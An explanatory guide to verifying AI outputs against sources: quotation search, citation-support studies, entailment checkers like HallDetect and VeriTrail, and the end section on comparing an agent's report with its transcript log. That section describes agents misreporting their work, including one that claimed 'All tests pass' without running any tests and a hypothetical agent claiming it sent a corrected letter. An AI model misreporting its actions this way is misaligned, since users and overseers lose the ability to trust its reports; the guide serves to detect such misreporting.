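Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, avoid that problem. OpenNovelty is a system that looks for earlier research that undercuts a new paper's claim to originality. When its language model decides that an earlier paper does so, the model has to quote both papers, and a program then looks for the quotations in the full texts. The program works with *anchors*, stretches of the quotation at least 20 characters long, and computes a confidence score:

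$$\text{confidence} = 0.7\,\bar{c} + 0.3\,h$$

Here $h$ is the share of anchors for which at least 60% of the tokens match, and $\bar{c}$ is the average proportion of matching tokens in those anchors. The program halves the score if the matched anchors are more than 300 tokens apart. A quotation passes if its score is above 0.6.

The halving rules out scattered matches, because half of the maximum score is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.6. This sensibly guards against quotations stitched together from distant pages. But the threshold is looser than it looks, because $\bar{c}$ leaves out the anchors that failed. If one of a quotation's ten anchors matches perfectly and the other nine match nothing, then $\bar{c}$ is 1, $h$ is 0.1, and the confidence is 0.73, so the quotation passes by the published formula. The check can therefore screen out quotations with no basis in the paper, but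 it doesn't establish that the wording is right.

OpenNovelty's handling of failed quotations is worth copying. If the program can't verify the evidence, it changes the verdict from "can refute" to "cannot refute". The researchers would rather miss some real overlaps than publish an unfounded charge against a paper's authors. They have run the system on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and list tests of its judgments as future work.

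### Two cases for a simple search

Some errors are so plain that the choice of threshold hardly matters. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had apparently published an attack on an engineer, Scott Shambaugh. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. The site retracted the article two days after publishing it. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called them a serious failure of the site's standards.

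Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* includes the reporter's statement that he had been trying out an AI tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". Such output is very easy to check because everything the tool returns should exactly match something in the source text. Any quotation that fails step 3 therefore needs a second look. Searching the source material before publication would have taken minutes.

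That search would have shown only that the words were absent, which is reason enough to hold an article back. It took more evidence to conclude that the tool had made them up, including Shambaugh's denial and the reporter's account of how he had worked.

The same check takes more work for a book, which can draw on hundreds of sources, and most of that work is collecting them. Steven Rosenbaum has said that a book of his contained 26 faulty quotations. An author can make the check manageable by keeping a list that gives the document and page, or the recording and time, for each quotation. Any quotation without a listed source can then be spotted before the search begins. For the rest, searching the sources separates misquotations from wrong attributions and from words that appear in none of the sources, and each of these needs a different correction.

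### When the words are there but don't cover the claim

A quotation can pass every step of the search without showing that the claim is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens with fourteen models from six companies. They asked each model 222 medical questions and told it to answer in two or three sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after every clinical claim.

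GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each of 74 subsections, it wrote one question asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one about how to discuss a decision with a patient. Two clinicians had reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions; one approved them all, and the other suggested changes to five. All the models received the same guideline sections, which another model had selected in advance, so differences in their scores don't come from differences in retrieval. The researchers describe the test as close to a best case because the guidelines contain the answers.

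They then put each sentence of each answer through a series of checks, which they call a *claim funnel*:

1. Does the sentence make a clinical claim that someone could check? A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decides.
2. Is there a citation? Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Does at least one of its quotations pass the search of the cited section?
4. Do the quotations that passed support at least part of the claim? An LLM judge, again DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sees the question, the claim and the quotations, and nothing else.
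5. Do those quotations support the whole claim?

The table gives the results for eight of the models, as percentages of each model's claims. The last column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after later search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
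| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Many of the small models' claims fail the early checks. For GPT-4.1 mini, this is partly because it tends to group its citations at the end of the answer. If each citation counts for up to five preceding claims, the share of its claims with a citation rises from 49.6% to 86.3%.

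All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the search, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. They usually covered part of a claim but left out a detail, and were rarely irrelevant. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended counselling a patient about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supports the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but leaves out the 12-week start.

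Added details of this kind made up 347 of the model's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the quotation, for example turning "should" into "must". Nine claims applied a recommendation to too wide a group of patients, and five presented an association as a cause.

Long sentences are part of the explanation, because they contain more details to support. More than half of the Opus 5 claims with a verbatim quotation had 35 words or more, and the quotations fully supported 28.1% of those. But quotations fully supported 72.1% of GPT-5.4's claims of the same length, so length can't be the only cause.

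The missing details were mostly in the guidelines. For claims with an added detail, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash look through all the sections the model had received and copy out a passage that supplied the detail. They then ran the verbatim search on that passage to check that it was real. This method found a real passage for 316 of 345 such claims by Opus 5 and raised the share of its claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%.

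The lower percentage is the share of claims that a reader can confirm from the quotations alone, and the higher one is closer to the share that is grounded in the record. Treating the other 62.9% as hallucinations would be a serious mistake. The 14.9% still unconfirmed after the later search isn't a hallucination rate either, because it includes claims that the search did not cover, such as those with no citation.

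All of these results depend on the LLM judge, so two of the researchers rated 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing its verdicts. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.858 between the judge and one researcher, 0.810 between the judge and the other, and 0.853 between the two researchers. One researcher disagreed with the judge on six pairs and the other on eight, and the judge always gave the lower rating. Of the 30 pairs that the judge called partly supported, the researchers considered four or five fully supported. If the same proportion held for Opus 5, its 37.1% would become roughly 45% to 47%. Thirty pairs are too few for a firm correction, but they suggest that the published figure is low. The researchers also didn't check the later search for missing evidence, so the 85.1% depends on the model's judgment that the recovered passages supply what was missing.

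Repeat runs support the same conclusion. Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two more rounds with the same settings, so 37.1% was the lowest of three results. The scores also depend on which model judges the claims, though the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 was wide under both judges. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found full support for 37.8% of those from Opus 5 and 76.9% of those from GPT-5.4, while Grok 4.3 found it for 29.6% and 64.1%.

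Some of the shortfall came from the instructions, which had asked for a "short" quotation. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5 mini. Nearly half of Opus 5's claims still lacked full support. Quotations became about 27% longer on average. This change is a good place to start for anyone who wants quotations that readers can rely on, since it takes only one line in a prompt.

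### Right case, wrong page

Legal citations are harder to check because they often give a case and a page without quoting enough to show whether the source supports the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models notice when the cited page doesn't support the sentence. He took about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, treated the originals as correct, and made three kinds of faulty version. He replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, replaced it with a different case cited earlier in the same document (possible only for the opinions), or kept the case and changed only the page number. The model saw the paragraph containing the citation and the text at the cited location, and had to decide whether the citation was sound.

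The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the citations swapped within a document. When a citation gave the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The true rates may be slightly higher, since a changed page can still happen to support the sentence. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

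In one example, a court opinion quotes the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation attributed a sentence to page 371 that isn't there. About two-thirds of the missed errors he examined had an explanation of this kind. So when a checker reports finding a quotation, that quotation also needs to be checked.

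An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 missed a wrong-page error in a passage that contained a quotation, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page in 92% of cases. The search would also raise some false alarms, for example when a quotation runs over a page break, so it should include the neighbouring pages.

Verma revised the prompt to tell the models to check for themselves whether quoted words appear in the cited text. All the models then caught more wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs. They also rejected more of the valid citations, by 1 to 25 points. The table gives four of the results for court opinions.

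| Model | Wrong pages caught: before → after | Valid citations flagged: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

Suppose ten out of 200 citations give the wrong page. At these rates, switching to the new prompt would increase the number of errors GPT-4.1 catches from about four to about seven, and its false alarms from about 21 to about 43. A lawyer would have to look up about 22 more sound citations to find three more bad ones.

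Besides the instruction to look for the quoted words, the prompt included instructions not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless the words or a close paraphrase were there. It also included an example of a wrong page. GPT-5 improved by 14.1 points on passages with quotations and 10.5 points on passages without any, so much of the gain must have come from these other changes.

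Letting a model reason for longer before it answers gave a better trade-off, at least for GPT-5.4, the only model Verma tested both ways. With the original prompt, longer reasoning raised the share of wrong pages GPT-5.4 caught in court opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%, while the false alarm rate fell from 15.6% to 13.1%.

Verma suggests that support checking may need two steps, one to find the relevant text and another to judge it. For quotations, a program can do the first step. The model then has the matched passage in front of it and only has to decide whether that passage supports the claim. (Claims without a quotation need other ways of finding the evidence.)

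### Letting software insert the quotation

Software can also prevent misquotation instead of detecting it. It numbers the sentences of the source, the model gives the number of the sentence to quote, and the software copies that sentence into the answer. The model never writes the quoted words, so it can't change them. LongCite, a 2025 project that Zhang, Chen and colleagues mention, trained models to cite this way, by pointing to the supporting sentences in the text they had received.

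A pointer prevents errors inside the quotation, such as a wrong number or an inserted "not", but the quotation may still not support the claim. In the medical study, every quotation from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 passed the search, which is the accuracy a pointer would guarantee. Yet the quotations fully supported 73.5% of Gemini's claims and 37.1% of Claude's. Copying whole sentences might help a little, since longer quotations were associated with better support when the researchers changed the prompt, but the model would still have to choose enough sentences to support the claim.

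The model also has to point to the right passages. A pointer to the wrong page of the right case produces an accurate but useless quotation. The surrounding text can also matter. Suppose a guide for tenants includes the sentence "The landlord pays for every repair" under the heading "Common misunderstandings". A pointer to that sentence produces a word-for-word quotation with its meaning reversed, and the reader will notice only if the software also displays the heading.

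The pointer also doesn't identify the speaker. If the model points to the sentence in which Ruth quotes her landlord, the software copies it correctly, but the model can still attribute the words to the letting agent.

Sentence numbers can change when someone edits the source, so the software should save the copied text and the source version along with each number. A model that can use pointers can still type its own quotations elsewhere in the answer, so the software should check those with the ordinary search.

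## Testing paraphrased claims against the source

Most claims in a model's output are paraphrases, and a search for exact words can't settle them. Suppose Ruth mentions that she emailed her landlord about the boiler on 4 March, and the next draft of the letter includes this passage:

> My boiler stopped on 3 March. You must repair it within 14 days of my written report, which I emailed on 4 March, and pay for electric heaters until then.

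Her tenancy agreement has a clause about repairs, but it is worded differently. To check the second sentence, a person or a program has to identify each claim it makes and decide whether the record supports it. Most automatic checkers do this in five steps.

### One sentence, five steps

1. Split the output into claims. The second sentence makes three: "You must repair it within 14 days of my written report", "I emailed my written report on 4 March" and "You must pay for electric heaters until then".

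2. Restore what the pronouns and other references stand for. The first claim becomes "The landlord must repair Ruth's boiler within 14 days of her written report". In the third, "until then" becomes "until the boiler works again".

3. Find candidate evidence. (If the output quotes its sources, the quotations are a starting point.) The repair clause in the agreement covers "any fault in the heating" and gives the landlord 14 days from receiving the tenant's written report, so a search for "boiler" would miss it. Checkers therefore search by meaning, or have a language model pick out the relevant sentences. For the heaters, the search will probably return the same clause, because nothing else in the record comes closer.

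4. Decide whether the evidence entails the claim. A text *entails* a claim if a careful reader would infer the claim from it. The other possible answers are that the text contradicts the claim, or that it does neither. The clause entails the first claim, as long as the boiler runs the heating, and Ruth's message entails the second. Neither text entails or contradicts the claim about heaters.

5. Combine the verdicts. Two claims have support and one is absent. A researcher comparing models might record a score of two out of three. For a letter that Ruth has to sign, one absent claim is reason enough to hold it back.

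### How finely to split

A program that splits too finely might break the first claim into "The landlord must repair the boiler", "The repair must happen within 14 days" and "Ruth has written a report". The record appears to support all three, but they leave out that the 14 days start with the report. If the deadline in the letter had been "within 14 days of the breakdown", the first two pieces would be the same and the check would miss the error. If Ruth had then waited until 17 March to write her report, the deadline in the letter would have been that same day, although her landlord had until the end of the month under the agreement.

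Splitting a paraphrase too coarsely makes additions easy to miss. A checker that judges Ruth's whole sentence at once may overlook the heaters, because most of the sentence matches the record. Metropolitansky and Larson found a real case while testing VeriTrail. One claim was that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, but the evidence covered only the member states. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that nothing mentioned NATO itself as a supplier, yet it marked the claim as fully supported.

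In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) tested a small entailment model on summaries of news articles. When the model compared each whole summary with the whole article, it caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 83% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. Their own system, HallDetect, uses the same model but splits the summary into claims and the article into chunks. It caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful summaries, but only 58% to 64% of those it flagged were unfaithful. Because HallDetect splits both texts, the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from splitting the summary.

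*ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, Findings of the ACL 2026) reports a smaller gain. When its checker judged three-sentence news summaries one sentence at a time instead of whole, balanced accuracy rose from 64.3% to 69.0% and macro F1 from 67.7% to 68.5%. Both measures give supported and unsupported items equal weight. Balanced accuracy averages the share of each group that the checker labels correctly, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two groups. The paper also cites several studies in which results changed with the size of the claims, and the best size seemed to depend on the checker.

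VeriTrail avoids this dilemma by breaking a claim into smaller parts to help find evidence for each, then judging the whole claim against all the evidence. For Ruth's letter, this method would keep the 14 days and the written report together when the verdict depends on both. A person splitting claims by hand can do much the same by keeping every condition, date, hedge and attribution with the statement it qualifies.

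### Checking each sentence in its context

Restoring references in step 2 usually takes an extra call to a language model, which can change the claim by mistake. Yin and colleagues skip this step by giving their checker, ContextCheck, the source document, the sentence to check, and all the sentences before it in the response. In their example, a response introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, and recommends "the former" to photographers. The next sentence is "Its body is made of titanium." The checker has to identify "Its" as the Stellar Pro's before it can confirm from the product specifications that the body is titanium.

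ContextCheck is a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that Yin and colleagues trained further on 96,000 labelled examples. One variant outputs only a verdict, and another writes out its reasoning first. The table gives macro F1 on three sets of sentences that depend on earlier sentences.

| Checker | Interview summaries | Council-meeting summaries | RAGTruth |
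|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCheck, verdict only | 91.4 | 92.2 | 83.6 |
| ContextCheck, with reasoning | 88.0 | 88.5 | 80.2 |
| Best other open checker | 80.1 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 89.9 | 85.1 |

ContextCheck leads other open checkers by 11 to 13 points on the first two sets but by only four on RAGTruth, where people labelled the errors. For the other two, Yin and colleagues kept only sentences on which four language models agreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases. All four models had also helped to label ContextCheck's training examples, and one, GPT-4.1, is also one of the checkers being tested. The labels look sound, since human annotators agreed with 118 of the 120 they reviewed, but the test may still favour a checker trained on labels from the same models.

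Context also explains less of the lead than the name suggests. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested the verdict-only variant without the preceding sentences, its score on the council meetings fell from 92.2 to 88.6, still about nine points ahead of the best rival. They also had GPT-5 rewrite each sentence so that it made sense alone, then tested MiniCheck-7B, a checker that doesn't use context. Its score rose only from 81.8 to 82.2 on the interviews and from 73.4 to 76.2 on the meetings. The preceding sentences seem to add about four points, and most of the rest of the lead probably comes from the training data.

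Leaving out the rewriting saves time, because rewriting every sentence with a language model first would at least double the number of calls. The verdict-only variant checked 623 sentences in 317 seconds on one H100 GPU.

ContextCheck gives one verdict per sentence, so it could reject Ruth's compound sentence without showing that the problem is the part about the heaters. A user could split the sentence first and still supply the preceding sentences as context.

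### Choosing the model that decides

Step 4 needs a model to judge entailment, and there are three main choices.

A small entailment model reads a passage and a claim together and outputs a probability for each of the three answers. The one in HallDetect has 435 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte of memory. It works best on short passages.

A fine-tuned checker is a model trained further on examples of supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck, released by Tang, Laban and Durrett in 2024, made this approach popular by showing that a small model could check claims against a document cheaply. Bespoke Labs later reported that a 7-billion-parameter version beat much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on standard tests. MiniCheck checks each sentence in isolation, a limitation that ContextCheck is meant to address.

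An LLM judge needs no special training. It can follow detailed instructions, read long sources and explain its verdict, but its results depend heavily on the instructions. In VeriTrail, Metropolitansky and Larson's prompt tells the judge to decide whether the evidence strongly implies the entire claim. When they replaced it with a short true-or-false question, VeriTrail caught 43% of the unsupported claims in a sample of answers about the news, down from 90%.

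RAGTruth (Niu and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough comparison. It contains answers, summaries and business descriptions that language models wrote from source material, with each conflict with the source and each baseless addition marked by annotators. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects results for whole responses. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the three tasks.

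| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked directly | 43.0 | 96.1 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 48.2 | 95.4 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, claim by claim | 53.3 | 91.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a database | 61.7 | 88.9 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 70.3 | 74.1 | 71.8 |
| LettuceDetect (396 million parameters) | 73.5 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
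| RAG-HAT (8 billion parameters) | 82.4 | 74.4 | 78.0 |

The judges in the table caught nearly every faulty response, but more than half of the responses they flagged when asked directly were sound. Checking claim by claim helped a little, and the database method from Vukovic and colleagues helped more. In that method, the model turns the source into database tables, queries them for each claim, and then reconsiders its first verdict. This takes five calls and about 4,500 to 9,700 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with one call and 800 to 1,800 tokens for a direct question.

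The last three rows are fine-tuned checkers, and the smallest of them beat every judge. Their advantage comes partly from training on labelled examples for the task. Yin and colleagues found the opposite order on a broader set of 14 tests, where GPT-4.1 averaged a macro F1 of 75.7, the better variant of ContextCheck 73.5, MiniCheck-7B 71.8 and LettuceDetect 68.8. So a fine-tuned checker is a good choice for a large volume of similar material, and an LLM judge is safer for material that no checker has trained on. The judges in both comparisons are at least a year old, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

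Even when a judge can accept the whole source, it may check claims more accurately if it receives only the relevant passages. Metropolitansky and Larson gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini entire novels and asked them to check claims from the books' summaries. The two models caught 31% and 18% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-4o caught 70% when it received just the 15 passages closest in meaning to each claim. Some of this gap may come from differences in the models' ability, but shorter inputs also did better in a related test. When GPT-4o searched news articles for evidence, VeriTrail's macro F1 was 81.0 with 40 sentences per prompt and 75.4 with 320. For novels, the number of sentences per prompt made little difference.

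### HallDetect's scoring rule

HallDetect shows how much depends on the last step, combining the verdicts. It has a small language model copy the claims out of the response. It then divides the source into halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths and keeps the whole text as well, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks. The entailment model compares each claim $c_i$ with each chunk $k$ and estimates the probability that the chunk entails the claim ($E$) or contradicts it ($C$). The claim's score is

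$$\text{Score}(c_i) = \max_k P(E \mid k, c_i) - \max_k P(C \mid k, c_i)$$

The strongest support and the strongest contradiction can come from different chunks. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with an article in which Mayor Ortiz speaks in favour of a light-rail extension and a council member votes against it. A response that claims Ortiz opposed the extension gets 0.18 for support and 0.86 for contradiction, a score of −0.68. (These numbers are illustrative.)

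If all $n$ claims have positive scores, HallDetect combines them into one number for the response:

$$\text{FED} = 1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \text{Score}(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

If any score is zero or negative, FED is 1. HallDetect flags the response when FED is 0.5 or more, so one confidently contradicted claim is enough to trigger the flag, however well the source supports the others.

The rule also flags some claims that the source doesn't strongly contradict. In the same example, the response invents underground parking at the new stations. This claim scores 0.06 for support and 0.21 for contradiction, and the difference of −0.15 flags the response, as the error about the mayor also does.

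For additions such as Ruth's heaters, both probabilities are probably small, so the verdict can depend on chance. Suppose a letter has nine other claims that each score 0.89. If the claim about the heaters scores −0.01, FED is 1 and HallDetect flags the letter. If it scores +0.01, FED is 0.43 and the letter passes. With only two other claims, a score of +0.01 gives a FED of 0.80, so HallDetect flags the letter either way. The individual scores are therefore more useful than the total, and HallDetect reports them along with the chunks they came from.

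HallDetect also has two limits that matter for long documents. It extracts at most ten claims, so later claims in a long letter may go unchecked. Its smallest chunk is a sixteenth of the source, which is about 50 words of a typical news article but two and a half pages of a forty-page tenancy agreement. The software cuts off text that is too long for the entailment model.

Within those limits, it performs well for the amount of compute it uses. On the news summaries, its F1 was 0.73 to 0.77, depending on which small language model extracted the claims. The same models scored 0.32 to 0.59 when used as judges. But on summaries of dialogue, nearly four out of five of the responses it flagged were faithful, and on medical questions a simple similarity measure sometimes did better. Oukelmoun and colleagues say the most important next experiment is a comparison with MiniCheck, which uses about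 as little compute and can work without the extraction step.

### Sources that pass through several steps

The model that writes the final output often never sees the original source. To summarise a long book, for example, a model may summarise each section, then summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one remains. Comparing the final summary with the book can show that a claim lacks support, but not where the claim came from.

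VeriTrail traces each claim back through the intermediate texts. It needs a copy of every one, with a note of which texts went into making it. For each claim in the final output, it works as follows:

1. Take the texts from which the model wrote the final output, split them into sentences and number the sentences.
2. Have a language model choose the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or any part of it, is true or false. The program discards numbers that don't exist and retrieves the chosen sentences itself.
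3. Have a language model judge the claim against that evidence. The verdict is "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive". If step 2 found no evidence, the verdict is "Not Fully Supported".
4. Go back one step in the process. After a verdict of "Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive", take only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After "Not Fully Supported", take the inputs of all the texts just checked, in case the search overlooked something.
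5. Repeat until the evidence comes from the original source, no texts remain to check, or there have been $q$ verdicts of "Not Fully Supported" in a row. The user chooses $q$.

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant summarises her messages each week, combines the weekly summaries into a case summary, and gives only the case summary to the model that writes her letter. The letter includes the claim "You have missed three appointments". In the first round, VeriTrail finds that the case summary supports this claim. In the second round, it finds only Friday's missed visit in the weekly summaries, so the verdict is "Not Fully Supported". With $q = 1$, it stops there. The case summary was the last text to support the claim, so the model that wrote that summary probably introduced the error.

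VeriTrail generally traces an error to the stage of the process that produced the evidence for the last round with a verdict of "Fully Supported". If the first $q$ rounds all fail, the error probably entered in the final output. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a final answer claims that problems with repairing electric-car batteries "contribute to sluggish retail auto sales in China". The closest sentence in the texts behind it says that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales, and doesn't mention China. VeriTrail found no full support in two successive rounds and placed the error in the final answer. It can't identify a stage if the earlier verdicts were all inconclusive, or a mixture of inconclusive and unsupported.

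Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two sets of claims. One had 734 claims from summaries of 22 novels. The other had 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. The answers were written with GraphRAG, a system that extracts people, places and events from documents and summarises them in groups. The table gives macro F1 and the average cost of checking a claim. VeriTrail and the retrieval method both used GPT-4o.

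| Method | Novels | News | Cost: novels | Cost: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, $q = 1$ | 74.0 | 76.6 | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, $q = 3$ | 84.5 | 79.5 | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| Judge with the 15 closest passages | 69.6 | 75.1 | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 62.2 | 72.1 | not given | not given |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 61.1 | 49.8 | $0.38 | $3.37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source or most of it | 60.7 | 62.9 | $0.06 | $0.54 |

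With a higher $q$, the test caught fewer of the unsupported claims, but a larger share of its flags were right. On the novels, raising $q$ from 1 to 3 cut the share of unsupported claims caught from 87% to 71% and raised the share of flags that were right from 44% to 76%. On the news, the same change cut the share caught from 90% to 56% and raised the share of flags that were right from 55% to 85%.

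A low $q$ also slightly changes what VeriTrail tests. With $q = 1$, it can reject a claim because the claim is missing from the last set of summaries, even if the novel supports it. That verdict is right if a reviewer wants to know whether the last model had a basis for the claim, but a check of whether the summary is faithful to the book should continue to the source.

Metropolitansky and Larson call the method cost-effective, but that depends on the model. With GPT-4o and $q = 3$, checking a news claim cost $2.12, about 50 times as much as with the retrieval method and only slightly less than their estimate of $2.41 for a human annotator. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and $q = 1$, checking a claim cost 9 cents for the novels and 14 cents for the news, and VeriTrail still beat the retrieval method.

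VeriTrail's verdicts on the novels were better mainly because a language model chose the evidence. When Metropolitansky and Larson kept the backward tracing but chose evidence by similarity of meaning, VeriTrail did worse on the novels than plain retrieval with the same number of passages in two of three settings. On the news articles, tracing also helped. The main reason to trace is still to find which step to fix. In GraphRAG, for example, 41% of the unsupported claims that VeriTrail caught and could trace to a step came from the reports that summarise each group of people, places and events, and 22% came from the final answer.

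These error locations are less certain than the verdicts. Different settings of VeriTrail produced similar distributions of errors across the stages, but they all use the same method, so they could make the same mistakes. If the search overlooks a supporting sentence in a later round, VeriTrail will place the error at too late a stage. Before changing a step, it's worth reading the evidence on both sides of it for a few claims.

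### Claims that checkers get wrong

Negation is hard to check because it changes few words. "An engineer came on Friday" and "No engineer came on Friday" will retrieve the same passages, so the checker has to tell them apart at the entailment decision. Claims that something never happened are harder still. No single message can establish that "No engineer has called since 3 March", and a checker that looks at one chunk at a time may find nothing for or against it. Vukovic and colleagues describe a response with a similar claim, that its passages didn't give the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, when the passages gave a typical range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A good way to check such a claim is to search the whole record for its opposite, in this case any mention of a cost.

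Claims that involve arithmetic are hard to check because the answer may not appear in the source. If Ruth's letter gives 18 March as the deadline for the repair, a checker has to add 14 days to 4 March. Writing out the steps helps. On CoverBench, a test with many tables and calculations, the ContextCheck variant that writes out its reasoning had a macro F1 of 69.5, compared with 63.9 for the verdict-only variant and 75.2 for GPT-4.1. However, the verdict-only variant did better on all three sets of context-dependent sentences. For dates and sums, it is safer still to have the model extract the numbers and let ordinary software calculate.

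Evidence can also be too spread out for the search to collect. In the simplest cases, the search misses a heading. One claim in the news collection was that Nike's clothing sales in North America had fallen by a certain amount. GPT-4o found the sentence about the fall but not the heading "NORTH AMERICA" several lines above it, and rejected the claim. Including the heading with every passage beneath it would prevent this. Other claims need facts from different documents. On HoVer, a test whose claims may draw on several Wikipedia articles, the eight checkers that Yin and colleagues compared had a balanced accuracy of 50% to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. When every checker does this badly, the test itself may be partly at fault, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a single search for such claims.

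Checkers also reject reasonable inferences. One summary described *Weyward* as a novel about the interconnected stories of three women. GPT-4o found all three women but no strong evidence that their stories connect, because the links appear gradually over the whole book. GPT-4o also accepted claims that the evidence didn't support. It accepted that a character named Charlie was eager to see "her husband Harry" when the evidence showed only that she was eager to see Harry. In another case, it relied on its own knowledge of Google and Oracle to accept that NVIDIA works with other "tech giants", although the articles never describe the partners that way.

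A checker could make both mistakes with Ruth's sign-up form, which lists her home as a rented flat in Leeds and her job as school librarian. "Ruth works in a school" is a fair inference, and a checker that rejects it is too strict. "Ruth works in Leeds" is likely, but a checker should not mark it as supported, because she could commute to another town.

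## Comparing an agent's report with its transcript log

Suppose Ruth corrects her letter and asks the assistant to send it. The assistant, now working as an agent with an email tool, reports, "I emailed your corrected letter to your landlord, and he has received it." Ruth's messages and tenancy agreement can't confirm this because the agent did the work after reading them, so any evidence will be in the transcript log.

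Searching the log for an email isn't enough, because the successful call it finds might have sent the old draft, with the sentence about holding back rent. Researchers have mostly studied the reports of coding agents, which often go wrong in a similar way. The agent did some work, but its report claims something different or more.

### From the claim to the call

1. List what the report claims. Separate actions ("I emailed the letter"), results ("the mail server accepted it") and outcomes ("your landlord has received it"). If the report gives only an outcome, work out which actions and results it depends on.

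2. Find the call that would have produced each one. Looking up the landlord's address is not the same as sending him an email. If a sub-agent did the work, the call will be in the sub-agent's transcript.

3. Read the call's output. A success flag may show only that a command finished, which can be less than the report claims.

4. Check that the call concerns the same thing as the claim: the same file or recipient, the same version and the same conditions.

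5. Read on to the end of the log. A later edit, a delivery failure or a second run with a different result can make an accurate statement out of date.

In Ruth's case, the log contains a call that sent a letter to the right address, and the mail server accepted it. At step 4, the reviewer opens the attachment and finds the old draft, so the log contradicts the claim about the corrected letter. No entry shows whether the landlord received anything, so that claim is absent. (A missing call counts against a report only if the log is complete, and some harnesses leave calls out.)

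### "All tests pass"

Programmers write automated tests to check whether code does what it should. A program called a test runner runs them and prints how many passed and failed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass." The relevant part of its log has twelve calls. Some read files, and every command the agent ran used grep to search the test files for text, so none of these commands ran the tests.

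"All tests pass" is a result that depends on an action, running the tests, and "all" means the run covered every test. At step 2, the reviewer looks for a call to a test runner, such as `pytest` or `npm test`, and opens any script the agent ran in case it started one. This log has no such call.

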